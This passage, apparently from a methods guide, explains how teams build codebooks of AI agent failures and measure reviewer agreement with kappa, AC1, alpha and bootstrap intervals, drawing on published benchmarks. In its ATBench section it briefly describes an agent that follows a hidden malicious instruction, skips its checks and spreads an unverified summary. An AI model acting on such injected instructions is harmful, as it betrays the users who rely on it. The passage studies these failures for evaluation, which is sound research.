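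The work of Li and colleagues' second annotator came close to this test, except in the training on other cases and the origin of the failures. Li and colleagues also applied the frozen codebook to 69 failures from 12 later studies, and 68 fitted an existing category. This result measures coverage, not agreement, and it is weaker than it looks because the 65 categories include general ones for failures that reviewers cannot classify more precisely. A failure placed in one of these also counts as a fit.

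### How many categories to keep

Li and colleagues compared their 65 categories with MAST's 14. About 63% of their GitHub failures and 67% of their failures from research papers fell into categories with no counterpart in MAST, whereas every MAST category matched at least one of theirs. This doesn't necessarily mean that 14 categories are too few.

Much of the gap is due to scope, however. MAST covers failures specific to teams of agents, and Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out problems that a single model can have, such as repeating text. Failures in an external tool or service were the most common type on GitHub, at 26.3%. They have no obvious place in MAST, but one extra category could cover them. MAST also makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, so a team studying coordination might learn more from its 14 categories than from the 65.

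Whether a taxonomy covers a given failure is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures individually and found that 39 did not fit any MAST category. Their category-by-category comparison put the number at 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures.

Adding categories also leaves fewer examples in each one. Nine of the 65 categories are for failures that the agent and its surroundings caused together, and only 36 of the 1,593 failures fall into them, an average of four each. The second annotator labeled 230 failures, which is fewer than four per category on average, so the kappa figures describe the list as a whole and are almost no evidence about most individual categories. Fei and colleagues have one category with a single case and another with three, and all four cases are borderline.

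Merging categories raises agreement, because reviewers who confuse two categories in the same group no longer count as disagreeing. Fei and colleagues' model judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75 on the 45 detailed categories and 0.83 on the four broad groups that contain them. But a developer learns little about what to fix from a group such as "cognitive depth and adaptability", which includes both shallow literature searches and missing baselines.

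A codebook can keep both levels. Reviewers assign the detailed category, and the team reports only the broad group until newcomers have shown that they can tell the detailed categories apart. None of these studies tested how many categories a reviewer can handle, so there is no good evidence for a fixed limit. A reasonable rule is to keep two categories separate if they would lead to different repairs, reviewers can distinguish them, and the sample contains enough cases of each to check this. Categories too rare to check can go into a broader one, unless the failure is so serious that even one case would matter.

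The list also needs an "other" category, with a required note on what happened. Without it, reviewers have to force unfamiliar failures into the nearest category, and the team never learns that its list is incomplete. When several notes describe the same kind of failure, the team can group them as it grouped the first ones and add a category in a new version of the codebook. Li and colleagues' one unmatched failure, which they call "context collapse", is a candidate for a new category.

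## Measuring agreement between reviewers

After reviewers have labelled the same traces independently, the team needs to measure how well they agree. The obvious measure, the share of traces with matching labels, is misleading for rare categories. If "dropped condition" applies to 3% of traces, two reviewers who never assign it will agree on every trace even though both missed every case.

### Cohen's kappa from a two-by-two table

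Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this kind of agreement. It compares two reviewers who have labelled the same cases. Suppose that reviewers A and B each decide whether "dropped condition" applies to 200 traces, with these invented results:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A says no | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The *observed agreement*, written po, is the share of traces on which A and B gave the same answer. Here, po = (6 + 180) / 200 = 0.93.

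The *expected agreement*, pe, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall rate of "yes" but paid no attention to the traces. A said yes to 6% of the traces and B to 7%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.0042 of the traces and no to 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.8742, so pe is 0.8784. Kappa is then

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.93 − 0.8784) / (1 − 0.8784) = 0.42

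The top of the fraction is A and B's agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. They got 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often than chance would predict.

Now suppose the same reviewers label 200 traces from another collection, in which the label applies to about half. They again disagree on 14.

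| | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 6 | 93 |
| Only A says yes | 6 | 7 |
| Only B says yes | 8 | 7 |
| Neither says yes | 180 | 93 |
| Observed agreement | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Expected agreement | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on negative cases | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Agreement on positive cases is twice the number of cases that A and B both marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses they gave. For the rare label that is 12 / 26 = 0.46, so when one reviewer says yes, the other agrees a little under half the time. Agreement on negative cases is calculated the same way, using the noes. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) argues for reporting the two separately.

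### Why kappa falls when a label is rare

The gap between 0.42 and 0.86 comes from the label's *prevalence*, the share of traces to which it applies. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) uses a simple model in which each reviewer makes random mistakes at a fixed rate. If that rate is 3.6%, two reviewers will agree on 93% of traces however common the label is. But kappa will be about 0.86 if the label truly applies to half of the traces and about 0.42 if it applies to 3%, so equally careful reviewers could have produced both tables.

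The labels are still much less trustworthy when the category is rare. In the same model, 96% of the "dropped condition" labels are correct in the balanced collection, but only 46% are correct in the collection where dropped conditions are rare. Reviewers rarely mislabel a trace that has no dropped condition, but the second collection has so many of these traces that the false labels outnumber the correct ones. So a low kappa for a rare label is a good reason to doubt the labels, but weak evidence that the reviewers were careless.

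Prevalence also complicates comparisons between samples. When a team adds likely examples of a rare category so that reviewers see enough of them, kappa usually rises too. The higher kappa applies to the enriched sample, and the team should expect a lower one on ordinary traces.

### The dispute over AC1

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. This is often called the *kappa paradox*, and some researchers regard it as a defect in kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two people rate 125 cases. Both say yes to 118, they disagree on seven, and they never both say no. Their raw agreement is 94%, but a statistic closely related to kappa is slightly negative. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition and proposes another coefficient, AC1.

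AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Cohen's calculation treats chance agreement as possible on every case. Gwet instead assumes that reviewers guess only on some cases, where they toss a mental coin and so agree half the time. Since nobody can observe which cases these are, he estimates their share from how evenly the answers split between yes and no. If π is the average share of yeses, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is highest when the answers split evenly. Half of it, 2π(1 − π), is the chance term. For the rare label, π is 0.065 and the chance term is 0.12, so

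AC1 = (0.93 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.92

AC1 and kappa are both 0.86 for the common label. Agreement on the rare label is therefore higher than on the common label by AC1, but much lower by kappa.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) point out that 2π(1 − π) is also the share of cases on which two reviewers with the same rate of yeses would be expected to *disagree* by chance. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. AC1 can also be high when the reviewers' answers are unrelated. If A and B had assigned their 12 and 14 yeses at random, AC1 would be about 0.86. If they had never said yes to the same trace, AC1 would still be 0.85, while kappa would be −0.07.

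The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment with known right answers, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars online, and assembled the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. They used how often pairs agreed on a wrong answer to estimate how often pairs agreed by luck, then subtracted that estimate from raw agreement to get the true reliability. Raw agreement predicted the true reliability best, followed by AC1, and kappa did much worse. In the most lopsided sessions, where 99% of the correct answers fell on one side, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa only 0.04.

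These results are a good reason not to read kappa as the share of cases on which reviewers truly agree. They are less relevant to finding rare failures, because Zhao and colleagues' standard gives every case equal weight. In a session where 99 of 100 cases have the same correct answer, two reviewers who always gave that answer would be right together 99 times and wrong together once. Their true reliability would be 0.98, even though they never identified the exception.

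The choice between kappa and AC1 therefore depends on what the team wants to know. In Gwet's example, the raters agree on most cases but never identify the same exception. Reviewers of AI failures are usually looking for exceptions, so kappa with separate agreement figures for positive and negative cases is the better default. A team can also report AC1 if it decides to before seeing the results.

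AC1 cannot make up for a lack of rare cases either. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas as low as 0.000 where one annotator gave the same answer every time, and cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who always gives the same answer has not shown that they can recognise an exception. Adding more cases that call for the rare answer would help more than reporting another coefficient.

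### Missed diagnoses in English general practice

A large medical review shows how much an overall figure can leave out. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,064 consultations at 21 practices. Two trained general practitioners independently read the notes on each consultation, looking for missed diagnostic opportunities, where the available evidence would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. If a consultation involved any new diagnosis, they followed the patient's records from at least three months before it to at least nine months after.

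Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues sorted the consultations into three groups: no new diagnosis, a new and accurate diagnosis, and a missed opportunity. The reviewers chose the same group for 79.4% of consultations (kappa 0.63), which the researchers describe as higher than in most comparable studies. But at least one reviewer flagged a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, and both did in only 35 (16.9%).

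The published counts can be rearranged into a two-by-two table for missed opportunities alone:

| | Second reviewer flagged it | Second reviewer did not |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flagged it | 35 | 101 |
| First reviewer did not | 71 | 1,857 |

Raw agreement on this question is 92%, but kappa is only about 0.25, and agreement on positive cases is 0.29. (The 16.9% is lower because it counts each joint finding once, while agreement on positive cases counts it once for each reviewer.) On the easier question of whether the consultation involved a new diagnosis, kappa calculated from the same counts is about 0.71. The overall 0.63 therefore reflects agreement on the easier question much more than agreement on the question that prompted the study.

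The review also had calibration built in. At each practice, the two reviewers worked through 50 patients independently, discussed every consultation that either had flagged, and then did the same with another 50. Overall agreement before discussion rose from 75.6% in the first half of the sessions to 83.3% in the second. Agreement that a new diagnosis was accurate, with no missed opportunity, rose from 62.4% to 71.6%. Agreement that an opportunity had been missed fell from 19.8% (23 of 116 flagged consultations) to 13.2% (12 of 91). (The paper gives the 116 as 166, apparently a misprint, since only 116 fits the percentage and the total of 207.)

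The counts are so small that the fall could easily be due to chance, and Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues call the results mixed. But a team that tracked only overall agreement would have concluded that calibration was working, even though there was no sign that reviewers had got better at identifying the same missed diagnoses.

After the discussions, the reviewers agreed on 89 (84.8%) of the 105 consultations that at least one of them still considered a missed opportunity. This figure is useful for deciding which cases to count, but it does not measure independent agreement. The reviewers also discussed only flagged consultations, so they did not catch anything that both had overlooked.

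### Which measure to use

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who each assign one label per case. Other designs need other measures, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains how to choose one.

| What the team has | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one label per trace | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, none of whom skipped a trace | Fleiss' kappa |
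| Missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered ratings, such as severity | Weighted kappa |
| Several labels per trace | Kappa for each category, plus alpha with a set-based distance |
| Marks on particular steps or passages | Agreement on positive cases, or a measure that allows near misses |

Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of reviewer pairs who agree on each trace. If two of three reviewers say yes, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that trace scores one-third. Kappa then corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from the overall share of each label across all reviewers. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014) warns that the single result can hide a pair who agree poorly. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three annotators labelled articles, and the pooled figure was 0.74, but the pairs scored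 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. Reports should therefore give each pair's score alongside the pooled figure.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used even when some reviewers have not labelled every trace. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used it for a panel of ten physicians who could abstain when a question fell outside their expertise. Filling the gaps with "no" would be a mistake, because a reviewer who never reached a trace has not judged that the label is absent.

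*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when two reviewers nearly agree. Suppose they rate severity as mild, moderate or severe. A disagreement between mild and severe counts twice as much as one between mild and moderate with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The team should choose the weights in advance, since they affect the result. For larger panels, the team can weight alpha in the same way, as Philipp and colleagues did for ratings of question difficulty.

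#### Several labels per trace

When reviewers can assign several labels, the simplest approach is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for each. An overall figure also requires a way to compare whole sets of labels. Suppose reviewer A assigns "dropped condition" and "calculation error" to a trace, and reviewer B assigns only "dropped condition". If the codebook has 14 categories, they agree on 13, so the *Hamming* method, which counts every category, gives 0.93. The *Jaccard* method divides the number of labels they share by the number that either one used, and gives 0.50. *MASI*, a variant of Jaccard, reduces the figure further when the sets differ, but by less if one set contains the other.

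Hamming agreement makes sense if reviewers considered every category and ruled most of them out. Menzner and Leidner compare this to an engineer who leaves most boxes on an aircraft inspection checklist unticked. If reviewers wrote down only what struck them, Jaccard or MASI is more suitable. None of these measures corrects for chance on its own, so the team should use the one it chooses to define disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

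The number of categories can also change the measured agreement. In a small worked example by Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four sentences using a list of 31 types of bias, but never used 20 of them. A version of AC1 for multiple labels gave 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 without the unused types, while a version of kappa gave 0.23 in both cases. A team could therefore raise its score on some measures just by adding categories that reviewers never use.

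#### Where the error is

Quotations show whether two reviewers who chose the same label mean the same step, but the team also needs to measure how often they do. Scoring each step as marked or unmarked would give very high raw agreement, because both reviewers leave most steps unmarked. When reviewers highlight passages of text, there is no natural way to count the places that neither marked.

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues address the same problem in medical imaging, where readers report abnormal findings but not normal ones (*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*). They assume the number of possible findings is very large. As the number of places that neither reviewer marks grows, kappa approaches the agreement on positive cases, which can be calculated without counting unmarked places. If reviewer A marks 30 errors, reviewer B marks 26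 and they match on 18, this agreement is 2 × 18 / (30 + 26) = 0.64.

The team has to define a match beforehand, for example as the same step or one next to it. James also describes *gamma*, a more complex measure that aligns two reviewers' passages and compares both their positions and their labels. Reporting agreement on location separately from agreement on category helps the team find the source of a disagreement, since a vague definition and a vague rule about where an error begins need different fixes.

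In the study by Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, reviewers sometimes identified different diagnoses in the same consultation, so the researchers compared the reviewers' judgments of each consultation as a whole. Two reviewers could therefore count as agreeing on a missed opportunity while having different diagnoses in mind.

### An interval from whole problems

A kappa from a limited sample should be reported with a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the two invented tables, the usual formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.18 to 0.67 for the rare label and 0.79 to 0.93 for the common one. The rare label's interval is wider, even though both samples have 200 traces, because its kappa depends heavily on the 20 traces that at least one reviewer marked.

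That formula assumes independent traces, so repeated attempts at the same problem usually make the interval too narrow. The *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can allow for this if the team resamples whole problems:

1. List the problems, keeping all of each problem's traces and all the reviewers' labels together.
2. Draw problems at random from the list until there are as many as in the original, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will appear more than once and others not at all.
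3. Calculate kappa from all the traces of the drawn problems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of them fall are the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose the 200 traces in the rare-label table are ten attempts at each of 20 problems, and all six joint yeses come from one problem. The chance that a resample of 20 problems leaves that one out is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. In those resamples, no trace has a yes from both reviewers, so kappa cannot be above zero. The lower end of the interval is therefore zero or less, compared with 0.18 from the formula. Resampling individual traces would understate this uncertainty, because only about 0.2% of resamples would leave out all six joint yeses.

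With a stratified sample, the team draws problems within each group and applies the weights in step 3. A few resamples may contain no yeses, which leaves kappa undefined. If this happens often, the sample is too small to estimate agreement on that category reliably.

Philipp and colleagues used this method for 200 medical questions, keeping all ten physicians' ratings together in each of 1,000 resamples. They note that the resulting intervals reflect uncertainty about the questions for that particular panel. Another ten physicians might agree more or less, and resampling questions cannot show by how much. This limitation is more serious for a project with two reviewers, because its interval does not measure how consistently other people would apply the codebook.

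Small samples give wide intervals for kappa even when the label is common. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, about 61% of the articles labelled by more than one annotator met the definition. The pair of annotators with the lowest kappa had 40 labelled articles in common, and their kappa of 0.47 had an interval from 0.16 to 0.73.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Papers often translate kappa into words using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

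| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but offered them as a useful guide. The bands do not account for prevalence, so the two invented tables are rated "moderate" and "almost perfect" even though reviewers with the same error rate could have produced both. The interval for the rare label runs from "slight" to "substantial", so describing its agreement with a single word would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

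The bands are even less suitable for AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses showed "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against using the bands for AC1.

Whether agreement is high enough depends on what the labels are for. With the rare label, A found 12 dropped conditions and B found 14. Those counts may be close enough for a developer who only needs to know that the failure is uncommon. But the reviewers agreed on only six cases, so the labels would not be reliable enough for collecting individual examples for retraining.

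### The minimum to report

James cites a review of 591 language datasets which found that many papers report kappa without accounting for imbalanced categories, sample size or the annotators' expertise. Readers need at least the following:

- The full table of labels for each category and each pair of reviewers, from before any discussion. From the four counts in a two-by-two table, anyone can calculate kappa, AC1 or whatever measure they prefer.
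- The prevalence of each category, how often each reviewer assigned it, and whether the sample was random or enriched with likely examples.
- Kappa and agreement on positive and negative cases for each category, including categories that nobody used. An overall figure can be added, with the measure the team chose in advance.
- A confidence interval for each main figure, with the number of problems as well as the number of traces, and a note on whether the team resampled whole problems.
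- The number of reviewers, their expertise and training, whether they helped write the codebook, and what they knew about the outcomes.

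## How far experts agree about AI errors

Experts usually agree more easily that a model's answer is wrong than on why it is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from research mathematics. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 proof problems, each written by a mathematician in their own area. Each problem's author grades the models' proofs without knowing which model wrote which. The grader gives each proof a score from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution) and answers eight yes-or-no questions about it, four of them about errors.

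To check the grading, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders.

| Question | Graders who agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did the model understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Is the solution useful? | 75.9% |
| Did it invent theorems, papers or results? | 74.4% |
| Did it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
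| Did it make a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

On the overall score, two graders chose the same number in 56.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.40) and came within one point in 89.6%.

The percentages in the table probably overstate how well the graders agreed, because they include agreement by chance and leave out every comparison in which either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable". In the benchmark's main results, graders found faulty logic in up to 42% of a model's answers, but each of the other three errors in fewer than 20%. If calculation errors were equally uncommon in the 144 comparisons, two graders would agree at least 68% of the time by chance, and the observed 70.4% agreement would mean a kappa of no more than about 0.08. The 66.7% agreement on faulty logic could mean a kappa of up to about 0.3.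 After correcting for chance, graders may therefore have agreed best on faulty logic, even though it had the lowest raw agreement.

The gap between agreement on end results and agreement on reasons is more robust. If between 20% and 80% of the end results were correct, 93.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at least 0.80.

Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies, and so rejected the proof. They expect this to happen less often in the benchmark's normal grading, since problem authors know their own problems better. That is plausible, and it makes the authors' labels more likely to be correct. But with one author per problem, nobody can check whether an equally well-informed grader would name the same errors.

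### Other studies of error categories

Annotators for *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test based on riddles from many cultures, agreed on whether answers were correct with a kappa of roughly 0.8. When they classified errors into 13 types, kappa was 0.41 with partial credit for near matches and 0.31 without it. Beesetty's comparison of a model judge with native speakers also found higher agreement on correctness than on error type.

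Low agreement on categories is not inevitable, however. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators labelled the work of AI agents on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students sorted errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people classified the reasoning of quantized models, which are compressed to save memory.

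| Study | Categories | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | 17 | 0.47 |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | 9 | 0.72 |
| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* | 6 | 0.91 |

The agreement score of 0.91 is less exceptional than it looks. One of the six categories is "no failure", so some of the agreement is about whether anything went wrong, which is easier to judge. The law students also knew the material well, because they had already rated the same answers for accuracy. In *AlphaDiana*, the annotators scored only 0.47, even though they gave the same answer in 86.8% of their decisions.

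### When the verdict is also a judgement

Experts agree so well on the end results in *IMProofBench* partly because they can look them up. A proof without a final number is harder to judge. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) gave five models 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Three people with long experience grading university mathematics judged every proof. They had a reference solution and did not know which model had written the proof.

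Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 for whether a proof was correct, which doesn't measure agreement on the type of failure. One pair's kappa was 0.77 when the models answered directly but 0.48 when they were prompted to reason step by step. Another pair's rose from 0.69 to 0.83. With only 55 proofs under each prompt, some of these differences may be noise.

So reviewers agree more on the verdict than on the reason only where they can check the verdict against something. Nader and colleagues report that at least two of the three graders usually flagged the same failure type, but they do not give a kappa for these types. Their breakdown is by topic and combines all five models, so two graders could have flagged the same type in different proofs.

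### Unsafe agents

Some reasons are also harder to agree on than others. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated records of AI agents at work, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label for where the risk came from (8 categories), one for how the agent failed (14) and one for what harm resulted (10). Three graduate students who had worked on agent safety labelled 50 unsafe records, and the researchers compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final ones.

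The students matched the final label 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk, 84.7% on the harm, and 67.3% on how the agent failed. The larger number of failure categories may explain part of the difference. The source and the harm are also often visible in the record, for example as a malicious instruction on a web page or a leaked password, but to name the failure, a reviewer has to decide what the agent should have done between the two.

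These percentages measure the students' agreement with a reference, not with each other. Two students matched the final failure label on 70% and 60% of the records, so they could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 30% to 90% of the records.

An earlier audit of the whole benchmark supports the same conclusion. Five researchers checked all the labels set by the program that generated the records. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 of 1,000 records but changed 165 of the more detailed labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe records.

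### Finding the weak boundary

A team cannot tell from an overall kappa which definition to repair. *Repair or Resample?* illustrates this with 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks. Its three annotators chose a main category for each failure and also marked every category that applied.

| Decision | Average agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Main category | 89.9% | 0.62 |
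| Agent violates a condition of the task | 93.9% | 0.70 |
| Agent repeats itself or stalls | 79.2% | 0.37 |
| Agent leaves a technical problem unresolved | 86.2% | 0.72 |
| Plan, action and outcome do not fit together | 88.4% | 0.69 |

(The 0.62 is a little odd. The final labels are spread over all four main categories, and with a spread like that, 89.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.86. The lower figure implies that the annotators had put most failures into one category.)

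Annotators agreed least on the category for repetition and stalling. It has the lowest raw agreement as well as the lowest kappa, so the category's rarity alone cannot be the reason. A fourth annotator later reviewed the labels and added 123 that none of the first three had assigned, 86 of them for this category. Apparently the first three were often unsure when a repeated action becomes a failure, or they overlooked the repetition.

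The researchers responded with a rule that an agent counts as stalled only if it repeats essentially the same action after the trace shows that its plan cannot work. One justified retry does not count as stalling, nor does a retry with new information. If a problem remains unresolved but the agent does not repeat itself, the failure belongs in the category for unresolved technical problems.

The rule settles many cases that the category's name leaves open, such as a single retry after a page fails to load. Reviewers still have to judge when a plan has become hopeless and whether a retry was justified. The paper reports no agreement figures from a new round of labelling under the rule, so we don't know how much it helped.

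### Four reasons for disagreement

Reviewers disagree for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Some disagreement between experts comes from unclear definitions. Most of the disagreement in *CulturalRiddles* came from its guideline, which left annotators to guess, for instance, where "hallucinated" ends and "right category, wrong entity" begins. In *IMProofBench*, graders can keep private notes on their own rules (the paper's example is "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic"). Such notes keep one grader consistent, but another may write the opposite rule. The *GTBench* graders first scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each decided alone which proofs scored 0.5 to call correct. In all three cases, the remedy is to rewrite the codebook so that everyone draws the line in the same place. A typical sign of this problem is repeated disagreement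 between the same two categories.

Reviewers can disagree because one of them missed the evidence. In *GTBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote almost 4,000 words per proof when it answered directly and about 7,600 when told to reason step by step, while GPT-5 wrote 243 and 310, respectively. The graders said they had trouble finding the core of Gemini's arguments. If one reviewer finds the false step on page nine and another doesn't, rereading the passage will help, but a better definition won't. In the English study of missed diagnoses, the doctors withdrew their flags from about half of the consultations after discussing them.

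Reviewers can disagree because their expertise differs. The mathematician who did not know a theorem had a clear definition of an invented result and had read the proof, but lacked knowledge that even other professional mathematicians may lack. The remedy is to assign a specialist in the narrow area, or at least to let reviewers look up each result that a model cites. Adding more generalists could make the review less accurate, because three people who don't know the theorem can outvote the one who does.

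An AI error can have several defensible causes. In one *ATBench* example, an agent reads a hidden malicious instruction, skips its checks and posts an unverified summary to a chat group. The benchmark has categories for failing to validate what a tool returned, acting without confirmation and spreading unverified information, and all three describe what happened. Annotators have to choose the one most central to the chain of events, and Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out valid alternatives. In such cases, a team may do best to keep several answers.

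A team can find out why reviewers disagreed by adding a short step after it locks the independent labels. Each reviewer sees the passage another reviewer quoted and the reason given, but not the reviewer's name, and chooses one of four replies: I overlooked this; the codebook does not settle it; I don't know enough to judge; or I considered it and stand by my label. Only the last reply suggests a real difference of view, and even then one of the two reviewers may be wrong.

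### Keeping the disagreement

The fullest attempt to preserve such differences is a benchmark by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. After interviews and a trial task, they hired three specialists with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Each specialist independently reviewed 289 records of agent teams, marked every step that contributed to the failure, and explained in writing why the step was wrong and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

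Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Agreement is better than these shares suggest, because when one expert marked a step, each of the others also marked it almost half the time on average (a pairwise positive agreement of about 0.48).

The researchers rank the steps by how many experts marked them and keep every step on the list, rather than choosing between the experts. They also include a language model's summary of the experts' reasons. A developer can start with the steps that every expert considers wrong and then look at the others. The argument for keeping every step is that experts have different ideas of a good strategy. If an agent starts by writing code, one expert may call that a mistake because they expected it to search the web first, while another finds it reasonable. A benchmark that accepts only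 one step as the correct answer would then mark a defensible diagnosis as wrong.

It is a good argument, but the 56.1% includes more than differences of strategy. It also counts steps that two experts overlooked and steps that one expert marked by mistake, and the study had no round in which experts responded to each other's marks. The study also deliberately gave the experts little guidance, so a codebook might have settled some of their disagreements.

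*Repair or Resample?* suggests that guidance helps annotators agree. Its three annotators practised together and had to choose the earliest step where the agents made an actionable error that led to the failure. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the failures. The comparison is loose because they marked only one step rather than every faulty one, and because in 71% of the failures only two or three steps came before the one finally chosen. Annotators who follow such a rule agree by convention, so their agreement does not show that later steps were harmless.

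### Vote, discussion or a senior reviewer

Many projects need a single final label, for example to count failures or build an answer key. *Adjudication* is the procedure for getting from several labels to one.

A majority vote takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. It works badly when only one reviewer has noticed something, and it would remove more than half of the marked steps in the benchmark of In and colleagues. It can also fail to produce a result. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators each recorded all the categories of a failure, its main category, and the step and its type. For 112 of the 536 failures, all three complete annotations differed.

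Discussion lets a reviewer who disagrees with the others point to the evidence. The law students resolved their disagreements this way, in a session led by the lead researcher. But reviewers may give in to whoever is more senior or more persistent, particularly if the person leading the session also designed the categories. It helps to require reviewers to cite a passage in the trace or a rule in the codebook, and to let them leave a case unresolved.

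*Repair or Resample?* used a senior reviewer instead. A fourth annotator read the full trace and all three annotations, and could overrule anyone.

| The first three annotators | Failures | What the fourth did |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 210 | Kept the annotation in 187, changed it in 23 |
| Two agreed | 214 | Sided with the two in 124 and with the third in 48, wrote a new annotation in 42 |
| All differed | 112 | Adopted one of the three in 77, wrote a new annotation in 35 |

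In 90 of the 214 cases where two annotators agreed, the senior reviewer chose a different label from the one a vote would have produced. That is a large difference, yet many papers cover this step in one sentence. We can't tell which procedure was more accurate, because no second senior reviewer repeated the work. The final labels may reflect a more careful reading, one person's habits, or both.

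*ATBench* used a third person in its audit to look only at cases where two reviewers disagreed. This saves a lot of time, but nobody re-examines errors that both reviewers made, and the 23 changes to unanimous annotations suggest that such errors occur. A team can estimate how common they are by also sending the third person a random sample of the cases on which the two reviewers agreed.

The right procedure depends on why reviewers disagree. If they overlooked something, a discussion is usually enough. If they lack knowledge, the specialist should decide. If the definition is unclear, the team should rewrite it and relabel the affected cases. The team should not treat the second mathematician's objection to a real theorem as a valid perspective. Keeping several labels makes sense in the remaining cases, where informed reviewers have seen the same evidence and still defend different ones.

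Keeping reviewers' differing labels is easiest when the purpose is repair, because a developer can try a fix at each suspected step and see which ones work. For counts, a team can report a range. In the benchmark by In and colleagues, counting every step that at least one expert marked gives about six times as many faults as counting only those that all three marked. If one model looks better than another at both ends of the range, the choice of adjudication probably matters little for that comparison. If the models' order reverses between the two ends, readers need to know, and they can check only if the team publishes each reviewer's original labels alongside the final ones.

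## Using a model to apply the codebook

Specialists in the study by In and colleagues took about 24 minutes per record. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to sort 6,028 agent runs by type of failure, which would take one person about 2,400 hours at that pace. A judge can also relabel everything when the codebook changes, which few teams could do by hand.

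A model judge with a misleading instruction can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Before relying on a judge, a team needs to know whether people can apply each category consistently, and whether the judge's labels match theirs on traces that were not used to write or adjust its prompt. Checking that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones is not enough.

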